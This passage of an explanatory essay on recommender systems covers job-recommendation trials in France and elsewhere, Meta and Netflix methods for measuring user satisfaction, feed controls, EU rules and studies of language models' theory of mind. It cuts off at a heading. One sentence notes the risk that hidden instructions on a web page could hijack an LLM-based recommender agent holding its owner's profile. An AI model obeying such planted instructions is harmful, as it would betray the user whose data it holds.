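A and B attract the same number of applications, so a system that predicts applications would rank them equally, although B is worth three times as much. A system that predicts hires would rank B above A but rank B and C equally. C is worth nearly 50% more than B, because when most people apply for a job despite poor odds, the typical applicant probably wants it a lot.

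The job-seeker in this model knows what she wants and always makes the best choice, unlike the owner of the smart pantry, who ate Doritos against their own wishes. Ranking by applications still goes wrong, because a yes-or-no decision doesn't show how much she stands to gain or lose.

### Jobs that fit and jobs within reach

Bied and colleagues started with two recommenders. The first scores each vacancy from 0 to 1 by how well it matches what the job-seeker asked for when registering. Occupation and skills each make up about a third of the score, pay 6.6 per cent and type of contract 0.3 per cent. The second, Vadore, is a neural network trained on past hires. Among people who had just found work, about 57 per cent got a job that Vadore ranked in its top 100 vacancies for them, compared with about 5 per cent for the first recommender.

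The two systems rank jobs very differently. In a comparison of 60,299 job-seekers in transport and logistics and 18,873 vacancies, each job-seeker's best vacancy by hiring score ranked, on average, 2,027th by stated criteria. Some extreme cases raise that average, but the median was still 381st, much further down than most people would scroll. For the typical job-seeker, the estimated chance of success was 2 per cent for the best vacancy by stated criteria and 6 per cent for the best by hiring score.

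### What job-seekers did with the lists

In the first experiment, in March 2022, the researchers emailed job-seekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, and 18,947 took part. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five methods and showed them that method's top ten vacancies. Two methods were the original recommenders. The other three were mixtures that dropped the vacancies with the lowest hiring scores and ranked the rest by stated criteria.

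People shown the stated-criteria list clicked on about 4.2 per cent of the vacancies. The mixture that kept the better half by hiring score raised this by 0.64 percentage points, and Vadore alone raised it by 0.46. Both methods beat stated criteria, but the gap between them is small enough to be chance, although Bied and colleagues take it as evidence that combining the two kinds of information works best. People applied for only about 1 vacancy in 200, and the researchers recorded three hires.

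The second experiment, in June 2023, had 30,973 participants and six recommenders. Stated criteria and a retrained Vadore were there again, along with four newcomers:

- XGBoost also predicts hires, but with a different machine-learning technique.
- Application predicts which vacancies people will apply for.
- Vadore.2 predicts hires using two extra inputs, the fit with each stated criterion and the predicted chance of an application.
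- The last is a half-and-half mixture of Vadore.2 and stated criteria.

Application and Vadore.2 roughly doubled the share of vacancies that job-seekers applied for, compared with the list built from their stated criteria. The original Vadore had no clear effect on applications. Job-seekers also rated the first few vacancies out of ten. The stated-criteria list averaged 4.9, while Vadore.2 scored 0.6 points higher and Application 0.8 points higher. When asked directly, job-seekers preferred lists built largely from behaviour to lists built from their own stated criteria.

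About one recommendation in 10,000 led to a hire, which implies roughly 30 hires in the whole experiment. That is too few to show which recommender gets people into work.

### The cost of predicting the wrong thing

Bied and colleagues couldn't answer the question from the hires, so they used their formula. They used the algorithms' scores for each recommended vacancy to estimate the chance that a person would apply for it and the chance that the application would succeed. They fitted these estimates on half of the participants and compared the recommenders on the other half, repeating this with 500 different splits. They also worked out which ten vacancies each person would have seen if France Travail had ranked all vacancies by estimated value.

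| Recommender | Chance of applying | Chance of a hire after applying | Value, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated criteria | 0.25% | 0.43% | 24% |
| XGBoost | 0.49% | 1.14% | 61% |
| Vadore, original version | 0.44% | 1.38% | 63% |
| Vadore.2 mixed with stated criteria | 0.55% | 1.54% | 73% |
| Application | 0.68% | 1.36% | 83% |
| Vadore.2 | 0.60% | 1.87% | 91% |
| Ranking by estimated value | 0.66% | 1.94% | 100% |

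By these estimates, if 1,000 people each looked at 100 recommendations, about 3 of the recommendations would lead to a hire with stated criteria, 11 with Application, 12 with Vadore.2 and 13 with the best possible ranking. Bied and colleagues conclude that the gap between predicting applications and serving job-seekers is real but modest. "Modest" is fair compared with the much larger gap between Application and stated criteria, but a loss of 17 per cent of the value is still worth avoiding for a national service that already has the data to do better.

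The gap is modest partly because few people apply for any one vacancy. When the share who apply is below 1 per cent, the value is almost equal to the chance of a hire, and the bonus for vacancy C's desirability shrinks to about 0.3 per cent.

Job-seekers also seem to consider their chances before applying. Random assignment changed which kinds of vacancy people saw, so the researchers could estimate what drew applications. People applied more often when a vacancy fitted their criteria and when they were more likely to get the job. A system that predicts applications therefore indirectly learns some information about hiring chances.

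Neither condition necessarily holds elsewhere. If a site let people apply with one tap, they would probably submit far more applications and put less thought into each. Bied and colleagues warn that the gap could be much larger where recommendations strongly affect whether people apply.

The two simplest hire predictors in the table did worse than Application, even though predicting hires should in theory be nearly ideal here. The likely reason is that hires are much rarer than applications, so a system has less data to learn from. A system can do better with a slightly wrong target and plenty of data than with a better target and little data. Vadore.2 did better than either because it aims at hires and also learns from applications.

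### How far to trust the estimate of value

The measure of value assumes much of what critics of behavioural inference dispute. It infers how much people want each job from their applications, on the premise that they apply only when it is worth their while. If someone applies because she is panicking about the rent, or to show an adviser that she is trying, the formula counts her application as a sign of a good job. It uses no data on whether she was glad to have taken the job.

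The model also assumes that job-seekers know their chances. Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026), in *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, asked people registered with France Travail how likely an application in their chosen occupation was to bring a job offer. The average answer was 21 per cent in the more pessimistic of two groups and 31 per cent in the more optimistic one. In the 2019 records that Bied and colleagues used to calibrate Vadore, 4.4 per cent of applications led to a recorded hire. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since people turn down offers and the records miss some hires, but a gap this large suggests that many applications reflect overoptimism as well as the worth of the job.

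The estimated chances of a hire are uncertain too, because they rest on those 30 or so hires. The researchers estimate that Vadore.2 would produce about 0.9 more hires per 10,000 recommendations than stated criteria, but the experiment recorded practically no difference. The margin of error includes the predicted gain, so this result doesn't refute the model, but it doesn't confirm that Vadore.2 leads to more hires either.

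The poor result for stated criteria does not show that asking people what they want is ineffective. France Travail chose the weights, and a formula that gives contract type a weight of 0.3 per cent would be little help to a job-seeker who cares mostly about a permanent contract. The criteria were also recorded at registration, so they may no longer match what the job-seeker wants.

Everyone in both experiments received recommendations, so the results can show whether one list is better than another, but not whether any of them is better than leaving people to search for themselves.

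### Trials that followed people into work

Trials in three other countries did include people who received no recommendations, and each chose its recommendations differently.

In Denmark, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022, *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*) showed job seekers occupations that similar workers had recently moved into. In the Netherlands, Belot, de Koning and colleagues (2025, *Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects*) identified common moves between occupations in millions of résumés and kept those that led to occupations short of workers. In Sweden, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023, *How can AI improve search and matching?*) used only clicks, recommending vacancies that people with similar click histories had looked at.

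| Trial | People | Basis for recommendations | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | About 92,000 | Successful moves by similar workers | Hours and earnings up 8.5–9.5% over a year where under half of job-seekers got advice; no gain where over three-quarters did |
| Netherlands | 30,129 | Common moves into occupations with good prospects | Employment up 5.2% and earnings up 6.4% after 18 months |
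| Sweden | 1.9 million | Clicks | Employment up about 0.65% within six months |

The trials covered very different people, so their results don't show that recommendations based on successful careers work several times better than those based on clicks. The Dutch result comes from about 10,000 people with no work at all who were searching in occupations with persistently poor prospects, so they had a lot to gain from looking elsewhere. The Swedish sample included people who already had jobs.

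Evidence from within the Swedish trial is more useful. Recommendations led people to apply more often for the recommended jobs. If those extra applications had succeeded as often as the usual ones, the chance of ending up in a recommended job would have risen by 3.1 per cent. They succeeded less often, so the actual increase was 2 per cent, about a third smaller. This is roughly what one would expect from the French model, because clicks show interest in a job, not the chance of getting it. However, people tend to apply for their best prospects first, so extra applications might succeed less often under any recommender.

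The Swedish figures are also preliminary. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot report in the 2023 version of their study that recommending a vacancy raised a person's chance of working at that workplace by 10 per cent, but in another abstract of the study they give 5 per cent.

Belot and colleagues didn't base recommendations on job-seekers' own searches because systems that learn from past searches tend to recommend more of the same, and the researchers wanted to suggest jobs that people wouldn't have thought of. A survey before the trial supported this approach. Most people were willing to consider other occupations, but their guesses about their chances there were almost unrelated to their real prospects. Someone who has never thought of a job and someone who has considered it and hates the idea both leave no clicks on it, but only the first would benefit from the suggestion.

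A small Swiss trial supports the same conclusion. Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025) gave just over 1,250 participants job recommendations based either on their past experience or on an assessment of their skills. Both kinds tended to help people find work. The skills-based ones were particularly effective for people who had little experience or whose previous job had suited them badly, and whose work history was therefore a poor guide to what to do next.

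### When everyone gets the same good advice

The Danish gains disappeared in regions where most job-seekers got advice, a share that Altmann and colleagues had deliberately varied. Their data on applications suggest that advised job-seekers competed with each other, because people with similar profiles received similar suggestions and so applied for the same kinds of job. Those without advice were no worse off, and may even have benefited as others applied for different jobs. Belot and colleagues, reviewing the Danish trial, describe the same pattern but give the gain in low-advice regions as only 4 to 4.5 per cent.

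Job-seekers who are recommended the same vacancy compete for it, whereas any number of people can watch the same film. Understanding each job-seeker's motives perfectly wouldn't remove this competition, because two people can want the same job for excellent reasons and only one can have it. Bied and colleagues left it out of their model, so their ranking could perform worse across a whole country than in an email to a sample of job-seekers. They suggest adding a step that spreads people across vacancies.

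The amount of crowding seems to depend on where the recommendations send people. Le Barbanchon and colleagues found little of it in Sweden. Belot and colleagues estimate that for every three extra jobs found by the people they advised, others missed out on one. This still leaves a net gain, because the suggested occupations needed workers. They based the estimate on a model fitted to the results and did not track the people who missed out.

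Altmann and colleagues also showed some job-seekers how many vacancies were open in the occupations they had already chosen, without suggesting new ones. Where fewer than half of job-seekers got advice, this information raised hours and earnings about as much as the recommendations did. Some of the benefit of a job recommender may therefore come from facts about the market, which a service can give people without predicting what they will do.

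### Asking what is holding someone back

Crépon and colleagues tried to find out what kind of help job-seekers needed before choosing what to send them. They asked people how likely they were to find work within three months, then used earlier surveys and employment records to predict how wrong each answer was. The people they call optimists gave themselves a 59 per cent chance on average, and 31 per cent found work. The pessimists gave themselves 16 per cent, and 19 per cent found work.

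The pessimists spent about two hours less per week on their search than the optimists but sent slightly more applications. A recommender with data only on applications could easily misclassify the pessimists as the more confident group.

In a randomised trial with 52,465 people, some received suggestions of related occupations. Among optimists who already used the service's website to apply for jobs, the suggestions raised applications to advertised vacancies by 11 per cent. A company that measured only applications would have counted this as a success, but the researchers could detect no improvement in optimists' chances of finding work.

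The researchers also designed a motivational message for pessimists. It encouraged them to search for longer and aim for better pay in the occupations they were already considering, rather than suggesting new ones. Among pessimists who had been putting in little effort, the message raised the share who found work by 2.9 percentage points. A follow-up survey found little change in people's beliefs about the job market. Crépon and colleagues think the message worked by giving people a higher standard to aim for, but this explanation is less certain than the effect on employment because only about a quarter of participants answered the survey.

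Pessimists who received the occupational suggestions mostly ignored them, as the researchers expected, but also became more likely to find work, which the researchers had not predicted from their diagnosis. Those who used the website nearly doubled the number of unsolicited applications they sent to firms, though nobody had designed the suggestions to do that. The jobs they found were more often temporary. Asking people about their expectations helped the researchers think of a better message, but they still needed the experiment to learn what each kind of help would do. Because they aimed the message at pessimists, the results don't show whether sending it to everyone would have worked as well.

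## What platforms report when they ask users directly

Like the French employment researchers, social media companies can survey people and then run experiments, but with millions of people at a time. Some now interrupt viewers to ask about the video they have just seen, and use the answers to adjust the ranking. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from the companies themselves.

### One question on Facebook Reels

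Facebook Reels is a feed of short videos. In January 2026 its owner, Meta, described the User True Interest Survey model, which it built because likes and watch time did not fully capture what viewers cared about. Each day Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks the viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5.

People who answer surveys aren't typical, so Meta reweights the answers to correct for who responds. In an invented example, half of viewers are heavy users and half are light users. The survey is answered by 4 per cent of heavy users but only 1 per cent of light users. Heavy users say that 50 per cent of their videos match their interests, and light users say 20 per cent. A plain average gives 44 per cent. Counting each light user's answer four times gives the correct figure of 35 per cent. This works only if the light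 users who answer resemble those who don't. If people swipe away from a bad video without answering, the result will still be too high.

Even thousands of answers a day cover a tiny fraction of what people watch, so Meta trained a small model to predict the rest. Its main inputs are predictions that the ranking system already makes, such as the chance that someone will like or share a video. It estimates the chance that the viewer would rate the video as a good match. The ranking formula uses this estimate alongside the others, giving likely matches a modest boost and pushing unlikely ones down. Meta also uses the predictions earlier, to choose which videos to consider.

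Meta compared the model with the rules it had previously used to guess people's interests. Precision is the share of a method's picked videos that viewers agreed were a match. Recall is the share of all matching videos that the method picked. The last two rows of the table are our calculations from Meta's figures.

| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
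| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Videos picked out of 1,000 | About 369 | About 411 |
| Correct picks | About 178 | About 260 |

The figures also imply that only about 39 per cent of videos matched viewers' interests. A method that called every video a poor match would have been right 61 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rules. This strongly supports critics of engagement. But the new model works largely from the same behavioural predictions, so much of the missing information must already have been in the logs, and Meta needed the survey to learn how to interpret it.

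In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent. Total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34 per cent. Meta also reports that people saw more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones. If the change in high ratings is relative, and about 39 per cent of ratings were high to begin with, roughly two more videos in every hundred suited the viewer.

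Ratings and engagement rose together, so Meta didn't have to choose between them. Khambatta and colleagues found a greater conflict between what people pick and what leaves them feeling better off. Meta's question probably avoids most of that conflict because people tend to watch what interests them.

### What an interest match leaves out

The man with the sore back might well give the frightening cancer video a 5, since cancer is now on his mind. So might someone spending two weeks reading about a friend's possible illness. A "matches your interests" rating is closer to a reflective preference than watch time is, because the viewer has to stop and make a judgement. It can identify a video that someone finished without caring about it, but it doesn't show whether the viewer was glad to have watched, or why they did.

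Meta lists "motivation" among the things that make a video a good match, along with mood, audio and production style. Viewers rate all of these together on a single scale, so a 2 could mean that the topic was wrong, or that it was right but the viewer wanted cheering up.

Most viewers don't see the survey on a given day, so the system still makes predictions about them from their behaviour. It has a better target to predict, but no new information about those viewers.

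Researchers at TikTok took a similar approach to bad experiences. *USM* (2024) describes surveying users in the feed and adding a model's predictions of their answers to the ranking, because logs contain far more positive signals than negative ones. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) goes further and treats a questionnaire answer as something that "directly reflects the user's true satisfaction". This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said nobody can avoid. It's sensible, but an answer given while scrolling may reflect the user's impulsive preferences.

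### Asking people whether they will come back

In *Retentive Relevance*, another team at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asked viewers how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They compared this question with two others, putting each to a separate sample across 18 countries. They measured how much each answer helped a model forecast whether the person would come back the next day, given that the model already had 28 days of the person's behaviour.

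| Answer added to the model | Number of answers | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% |
| Did the video match your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% |
| Was it worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return for more like this? | 63,708 | 83.0% |

The question about returning raised accuracy from 73 to 76 per cent for people with little history on the platform. Neither of the other two questions made a statistically significant difference in either group. Asking people directly about their intentions gave the forecasters information that a long record did not, as it did with the court clients who replied "YES" to a text message.

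But the question that won asks people to predict their own behaviour, which they can do without approving of it. The owner of the smart pantry could truthfully answer "very likely" about the Doritos. A company that picks survey questions by how well they predict return visits will tend to drop "Was it worth your time?", although the answer to that is closer to what a user would want the company to know. The problem would be worse on a job board, because people who find a good job stop visiting. A board that aimed for return visits could favour vacancies that keep people looking.

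Retention, the industry's word for users coming back, is arguably better evidence of value than long sessions, because in the two-selves model the reflective self decides to open the app. The argument fails for people who open the app from habit, which is the problem Neil Hunt described at Netflix.

The survey answers give the argument some support. Users' plans to return had a correlation of 0.63 with finding videos worth their time. The correlation averaged 0.69 for subjects such as learning and do-it-yourself, and 0.51 for subjects such as celebrities, technology and fashion, where plans to return were more strongly correlated with interest.

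Bakhshi and colleagues then built a model to predict the answer for every video and used it to adjust a live ranking. They boosted a video if the predicted chance of a favourable answer was above 0.76 and demoted it if the chance was below 0.38. They set the lower threshold so that about 60 per cent of demotions would be right. Leaving neutral answers aside, viewers would have said they'd come back for about four in ten of the demoted videos.

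The effects over 14 days were mostly small. Visits per user rose by 0.03 per cent, with a margin of error almost as large as the increase. Likes rose by 0.17 per cent and skips fell by 0.19 per cent. Complaints changed more, with reported content falling by 1.36 per cent and presses of the "Not interested" button by 2.6 per cent. The fall in complaints is the better evidence that users benefited, since people seldom report a video they were pleased to see.

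The question that greatly improved forecasts had little effect on visits, possibly because the answer often reveals something about the person rather than the video. Someone about to take a break from social media will say "unlikely" whatever is on the screen, and no ranking will change that. A good predictor of an outcome may therefore be a poor way of changing it. The interest question showed the reverse pattern. It didn't improve the forecast of return visits, but Meta says that ranking by it improved retention.

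The 2025 preprint of *Retentive Relevance* called the improvements "substantial". Bakhshi and colleagues dropped that word from the published abstract, and they acknowledge that a two-week test cannot show whether users benefit in the long run. They also warn of the risk of pursuing retention at the expense of well-being, but they report no well-being outcomes.

### What Netflix would lose without a title

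A title can also get a lot of plays because the recommender placed it prominently. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix separates this effect from the title's own appeal. Netflix estimates how much engagement it would lose if it removed the title and the recommender filled the gap with its next-best choice.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people watch a hit, and 95 of them would have watched something else if it hadn't been there. Another 20 people watch a documentary, and only 5 of them would have watched something else. Netflix would lose 5 plays by removing the hit and 15 by removing the documentary, even though the hit has five times as many plays.

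Netflix can estimate these losses without removing anything, because it deliberately varies some of what it shows and records the probability of each choice. Analysts look for occasions when the system happened to show what it would have shown without the item. They give the less probable occasions more weight, much as search engineers correct clicks for position. For the rows of titles on the homepage, they multiply two numbers:

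contribution = gain when the row is eligible × share of homepages where it is eligible

A row that adds 0.08 plays on 10 per cent of homepages contributes 0.008 plays per homepage overall, and one that adds 0.01 plays on 90 per cent contributes 0.009. These totals are nearly equal, but the first row matters far more to the people it suits. Guo and colleagues checked the estimates against 11 experiments in which Netflix removed rows, and the estimates accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in the measured losses. The method also helped engineers discover that the system had been assigning some of its positive training examples wrongly, after one title's score suddenly dipped while those of similar titles held steady.

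This is careful causal work on a question that can't be answered from raw logs. But it still measures engagement, and it is intended for people who curate content and build models. A series that keeps someone up until three in the morning would score highly if they would have gone to bed earlier with anything duller to watch, even if they regretted staying up the next day.

Another Netflix experiment provides some support for behavioural prediction. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports that better recommendations raised engagement while moving plays from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. The increase held steady or grew throughout the experiment. The paper's explanation is that the hits had often been poor matches for the people who saw them. Better prediction apparently helped people with less common tastes, and it didn't require understanding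 why they liked what they liked.

### Requests in users' own words

Unlike surveys, which go to a small random sample of users, feedback controls are available to anyone who looks for them. Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) announced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, which the company later renamed "Interested" and "Not interested". Engineers at Meta noted at the time that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see fewer like it. Someone might like a friend's dull post to show support, and a system that recorded only the like would wrongly infer that they wanted more such posts.

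On 13 October 2026 Facebook began to accept requests in ordinary language. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes an editable list of the interests the system has inferred for a user, and a chatbot that takes requests. After someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about the post. Meta says recommendations then change in real time.

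Two other Meta services, Instagram and Threads, have similar tools. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained that ranking systems store each post as a set of coordinates, with similar posts close together, but that nobody could read those coordinates. Language models can now describe a cluster of posts in words, so a platform can show users a list of their supposed interests and let them correct it. On Threads, users can publish a request that begins "Dear Algo" or make one privately. According to Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution*, they can set a private request to last one, three or seven days.

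Users can tell these systems things that their clicks don't show. The man with the sore back could tell Facebook that videos about cancer frighten him and that he only wants exercises. But Trattner notes that Meta combines such requests with its existing signals. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that when someone adds a topic, Meta gives it extra weight only for a limited period. After that, Meta presumably ranks the topic by clicks and watch time like any other, so a subscriber who asks for documentaries but keeps watching sitcoms may soon have a feed full of sitcoms again.

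### When an instruction conflicts with later behaviour

Suppose a woman tells her feed to stop recommending disaster videos, and a week later she watches one to the end. She may have changed her mind, or she may have been unable to look away, which was why she gave the instruction. Trattner thinks the platform should follow the instruction. If she pauses a topic for a month, the pause should end early only if she deliberately changes it, not because she reads one related article.

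Instagram lets users reset their feed, but the system then starts learning from their behaviour again, so a person who keeps giving in to the same temptation could soon have the same feed back. Trattner would rather let people remove one inferred interest and keep the rest.

One objection to relying on users' instructions is that they can be as misleading as clicks. Popowski and colleagues found that people describing their ideal feed leave out much of what they want, and a reader who bans "politics" in a bad week may miss news about her own town council. Trattner's proposals address part of this problem. Users could choose between seeing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it indefinitely, and the platform would explain how it had interpreted each request. Accounts the user follows would stay in the feed, and search would still work. The platform could keep adapting its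 response to a vague "show less" based on the user's behaviour. The strict rule would apply only to definite requests, which seems right because a control that stops working whenever the user is tempted is useless to anyone who wanted help with temptation.

Trattner proposes testing controls over time:

- Does an excluded topic come back before the agreed date?
- Does "show less" reduce a topic's frequency compared with a suitable baseline?
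- Can people understand what has replaced the topic, and change their minds?

The effect of a control is easy to misjudge because feeds also change for other reasons. Suppose that disaster videos make up 20 per cent of a user's feed just after an earthquake and 8 per cent a month after she asks for fewer. If they have dropped to 10 per cent for similar users who asked for nothing, her request accounts for only 2 points of the 12-point drop. A good test would randomly choose which volunteers use the control. Trattner warns that passing such tests would not show that controls reduce polarisation or improve mental health, and that controls can't replace safe default settings for the many people who never open the menu.

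The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users some control over recommenders. Article 27 requires platforms to disclose their recommenders' main parameters and any ways that users can influence the results. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to choose and switch between them directly. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, the use of personal data to build a picture of someone. A common example is a chronological feed of followed accounts. Such a feed doesn't infer what users want from their behaviour, but it doesn't follow their considered wishes either. In the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, users wanted the chronological tweets slightly less than the ones the algorithm chose.

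Neither article creates a general right to a full reset. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors come closer to what Trattner wants, since they recommend permanent resets and feedback that has swift, direct and lasting effects. Platforms don't have to follow the guidelines, but regulators consider them when judging whether a platform is meeting its duties to children. The Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which Trattner sees as a chance to extend lasting controls to adults.

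### What outsiders can check

A company's own experiments are good evidence on the narrow question of whether a change in ranking affected users' ratings. Meta assigned users to two rankings at random, so if ratings rose under one of them, the ranking is very likely the cause. No university could match the scale. An independent trial as large as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, with just under 10,000 participants, could not detect a 0.03 per cent change in visits.

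Outsiders have to trust Meta on much of the rest, because Bakhshi and colleagues say their data and systems are proprietary and can't be shared. Their table of experimental results lists only statistically significant changes, so readers can't see which measures stayed the same. Nobody outside Meta can ask the people who gave a video a 5 whether they still thought well of it a month later.

Users can learn a little from public descriptions. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* explains that the company ranks reels higher if it predicts they will provide more value to the viewer, and that hiding a reel leads to fewer like it. A user can roughly check the claim about hiding by hiding some reels and counting how many similar ones appear afterwards. Checking the claim about ranking would require knowing what Meta means by value.

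Meta's choice of measures is also hard to examine from outside. It reports that every use of the survey model that it tried and deployed improved retention on its "tier 0" measures, apparently the ones it treats as most important. That result is less impressive if Meta tried many uses and dropped the ones that failed. Its report might leave out a change that made people more satisfied but led them to visit less often. Outsiders would learn more about Meta's priorities from a published trial with that result, and from what Meta decided to do next, than from another trial in which every measure improved.

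## Whether language models can supply the missing motives

Meta's surveys reduce a viewer's opinion to a number from 1 to 5, and its newer controls add people's requests to a ranking that still learns from behaviour. A language model could instead ask people what they want and why, read their answers in their own words, and rank content by those answers. Whether this would work depends on how well these models interpret motives and on what companies train them to do with the answers.

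### Ranking by what people say they want

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues first proposed recommenders of this kind in a paper circulated in 2024, and argue for them in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2025). Like other critics, they think behaviour is a poor guide to people's considered wishes. They add that relying on it requires companies to watch everyone closely and favours the largest platforms, because they collect the most data.

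Their alternative has four parts:

1. A description of the user's preferences in ordinary language, which the user can read and correct.
2. A record of what the feed has recently contained, such as how varied it was.
3. A way of finding candidates, either within one platform or by sending a software agent out across the web.
4. A language model that compares each candidate with the description and ranks the results.

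People could describe to this system what they were trying to learn, ask why a particular article had appeared, and edit the description if the answer revealed a misunderstanding. Lazar and colleagues think a company could then stop collecting clicks without making its recommendations worse. They cite early evidence that written profiles of people's tastes work about as well as a standard method based on past ratings.

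Users can say things in words that a log of their behaviour does not show. They can describe a need before they act on it. For example, a woman who lost her job yesterday can explain that she needs work by the end of the month and would take a warehouse shift, although she has never clicked on one. Words can also distinguish people whose logs look identical, such as the frightened viewer and the curious one, and express wishes that no click could register. Lazar and colleagues give the example of someone who wants public debate to serve democracy but has no button to press to say so.

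A language model also has an advantage over a click predictor when it has to guess at motives. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that nobody can infer what people want from their behaviour without assumptions about what people are like, and a model trained on vast amounts of human writing has learned many such assumptions. Given that a man with back pain watched a video about cancer at three in the morning, it will probably suggest fear before delight as his motive. That guess is sensible, but it relies on what people are like in general, so such guesses will be least reliable for people whose reasons are unusual.

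Lazar and colleagues concede that there is no easy way to spare users the extra effort, and that language models had not yet been shown to track one person's values over a long period. They also worry about security, because a web page can contain hidden instructions that hijack an agent, and this agent would hold a detailed description of its owner.

### Predicting actions and inferring desires

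Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to explain and predict what people do from their beliefs and desires. In people, the ability to predict an action from a desire comes with the ability to infer the desire from the action. If you know that Jason likes apples, you can predict that he will cross a room to get one, and if you see him cross the room for an apple, you can infer that he likes them. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka et al., 2026) tested whether the same is true of a language model.

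In the first setting, Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The researchers told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, what was in each container, what Jason believed was in it and which fruit he liked, then asked which one he would open. They tested all 243 combinations. GPT-4o's answers agreed best with a simple model of a rational person who weighs beliefs, desires and effort. But the test was fairly easy, because the rational answer was the nearby box 85 per cent of the time.

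The second setting posed the same puzzle with film genres instead of fruits and a wait instead of a walk. One film started in 5 minutes and the other in 90. A system that applied a general understanding of people should have given matching answers in both settings. The researchers also reversed the task, giving GPT-4o the action and asking for the belief, the desire or both.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings |
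|---|---|
| What the person believes | 0.78 |
| What the person will do | 0.48 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |
| What the person wants | 0.18 |

A recommender would need the last of these most, and it carried over worst.

Muchovej and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o's answers were consistent within a single setting. When the model inferred a desire from Jason's choice, it often also predicted that a person with that desire would make that choice, but not reliably. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, the shorter version by Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports 81 to 89 per cent agreement for the film festival. This is less impressive than it sounds, since there were only two possible choices. A stricter test compared the model's inferences with the probabilities implied by its own predictions, and the two were mostly unrelated.

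I would not put much weight on the 0.18 by itself. Jason's choice often reveals nothing about his tastes. If he believes that both containers hold apples, he will open the nearer one whether he loves apples or is merely hungry. The model's answer then has to rest on an estimate of how many people like apples, and that estimate may reasonably differ for romantic films. In the 2025 version, the researchers also mention a flaw in how they read off the probability of the word "dislikes", though they doubt that it changed the results. They tested one model, in November 2024, and newer models had replaced it by the time the paper came out.

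*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found a similar split in other models. Its questions came from short stories, and the clearest results were for stories in which each question had two possible answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, identified the character's state of mind 99.4 per cent of the time, but predicted what the character would do only 28.9 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so the model was making a systematic mistake. Perhaps it predicted what a fully informed person would do, even after correctly answering that the character wasn't informed.

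Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised its score to 63.2 per cent, and a little extra training on related questions brought it to 69.7. Much of the problem was therefore that the model did not use an answer it could already give. This should encourage engineers, who can build a recommender to supply the reminder. The largest of the three models in this study has 20 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

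Both studies used invented characters, but *RecToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2025) used 336 real conversations in which one person recommended films to another. It tested five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, with more than 20,000 questions about what each speaker was thinking and would do next. The table gives the models' average results on questions about the person looking for a film.

| Question about the person looking for a film | Humans | Models | Random guessing |
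|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person likely to watch the film? | 98% | 86% | 50% |
| What is this remark for? (4 broad purposes) | 83% | 56% | 7% |
| What is this remark for? (16 narrow purposes) | 60% | 28% | 0% |
| What will this person do next in the conversation? | 85% | 31% | 7% |
| Would a given next step work? | 97% | 35% | 50% |

The models did best on the first question, "Is this person likely to watch the film?" Li and colleagues classify it as a test of understanding desires, but it calls for a forecast, which an ordinary recommender could make from clicks. The purposes are things people do in conversation, such as asking for a suggestion or giving feedback. None of the questions covers why someone wants a Christmas film. A model could get every answer right without distinguishing a father choosing something for his children from a man spending Christmas alone.

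Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained one of the newest systems, Chiron, on nearly 300,000 records of people's writing, questionnaires and choices. It learned both to estimate traits such as anxiety or honesty and to predict answers that the researchers had held back. Across 29 kinds of task, it predicted 50 per cent of individuals' answers correctly, compared with 39 to 42 per cent for leading general-purpose models. Its trait estimates had a correlation of 0.39 with people's reports about themselves, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for the general-purpose models.

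Chiron is better, but a correlation of 0.39 still leaves about 85 per cent of the differences between people unexplained, and most of the "behaviour" it predicts is answers to questionnaires. A trait is also not a motive, since an anxious man may watch a video about cancer because it frightens him or because his sister, a nurse, appears in it.

### Centaur and the dispute over prediction

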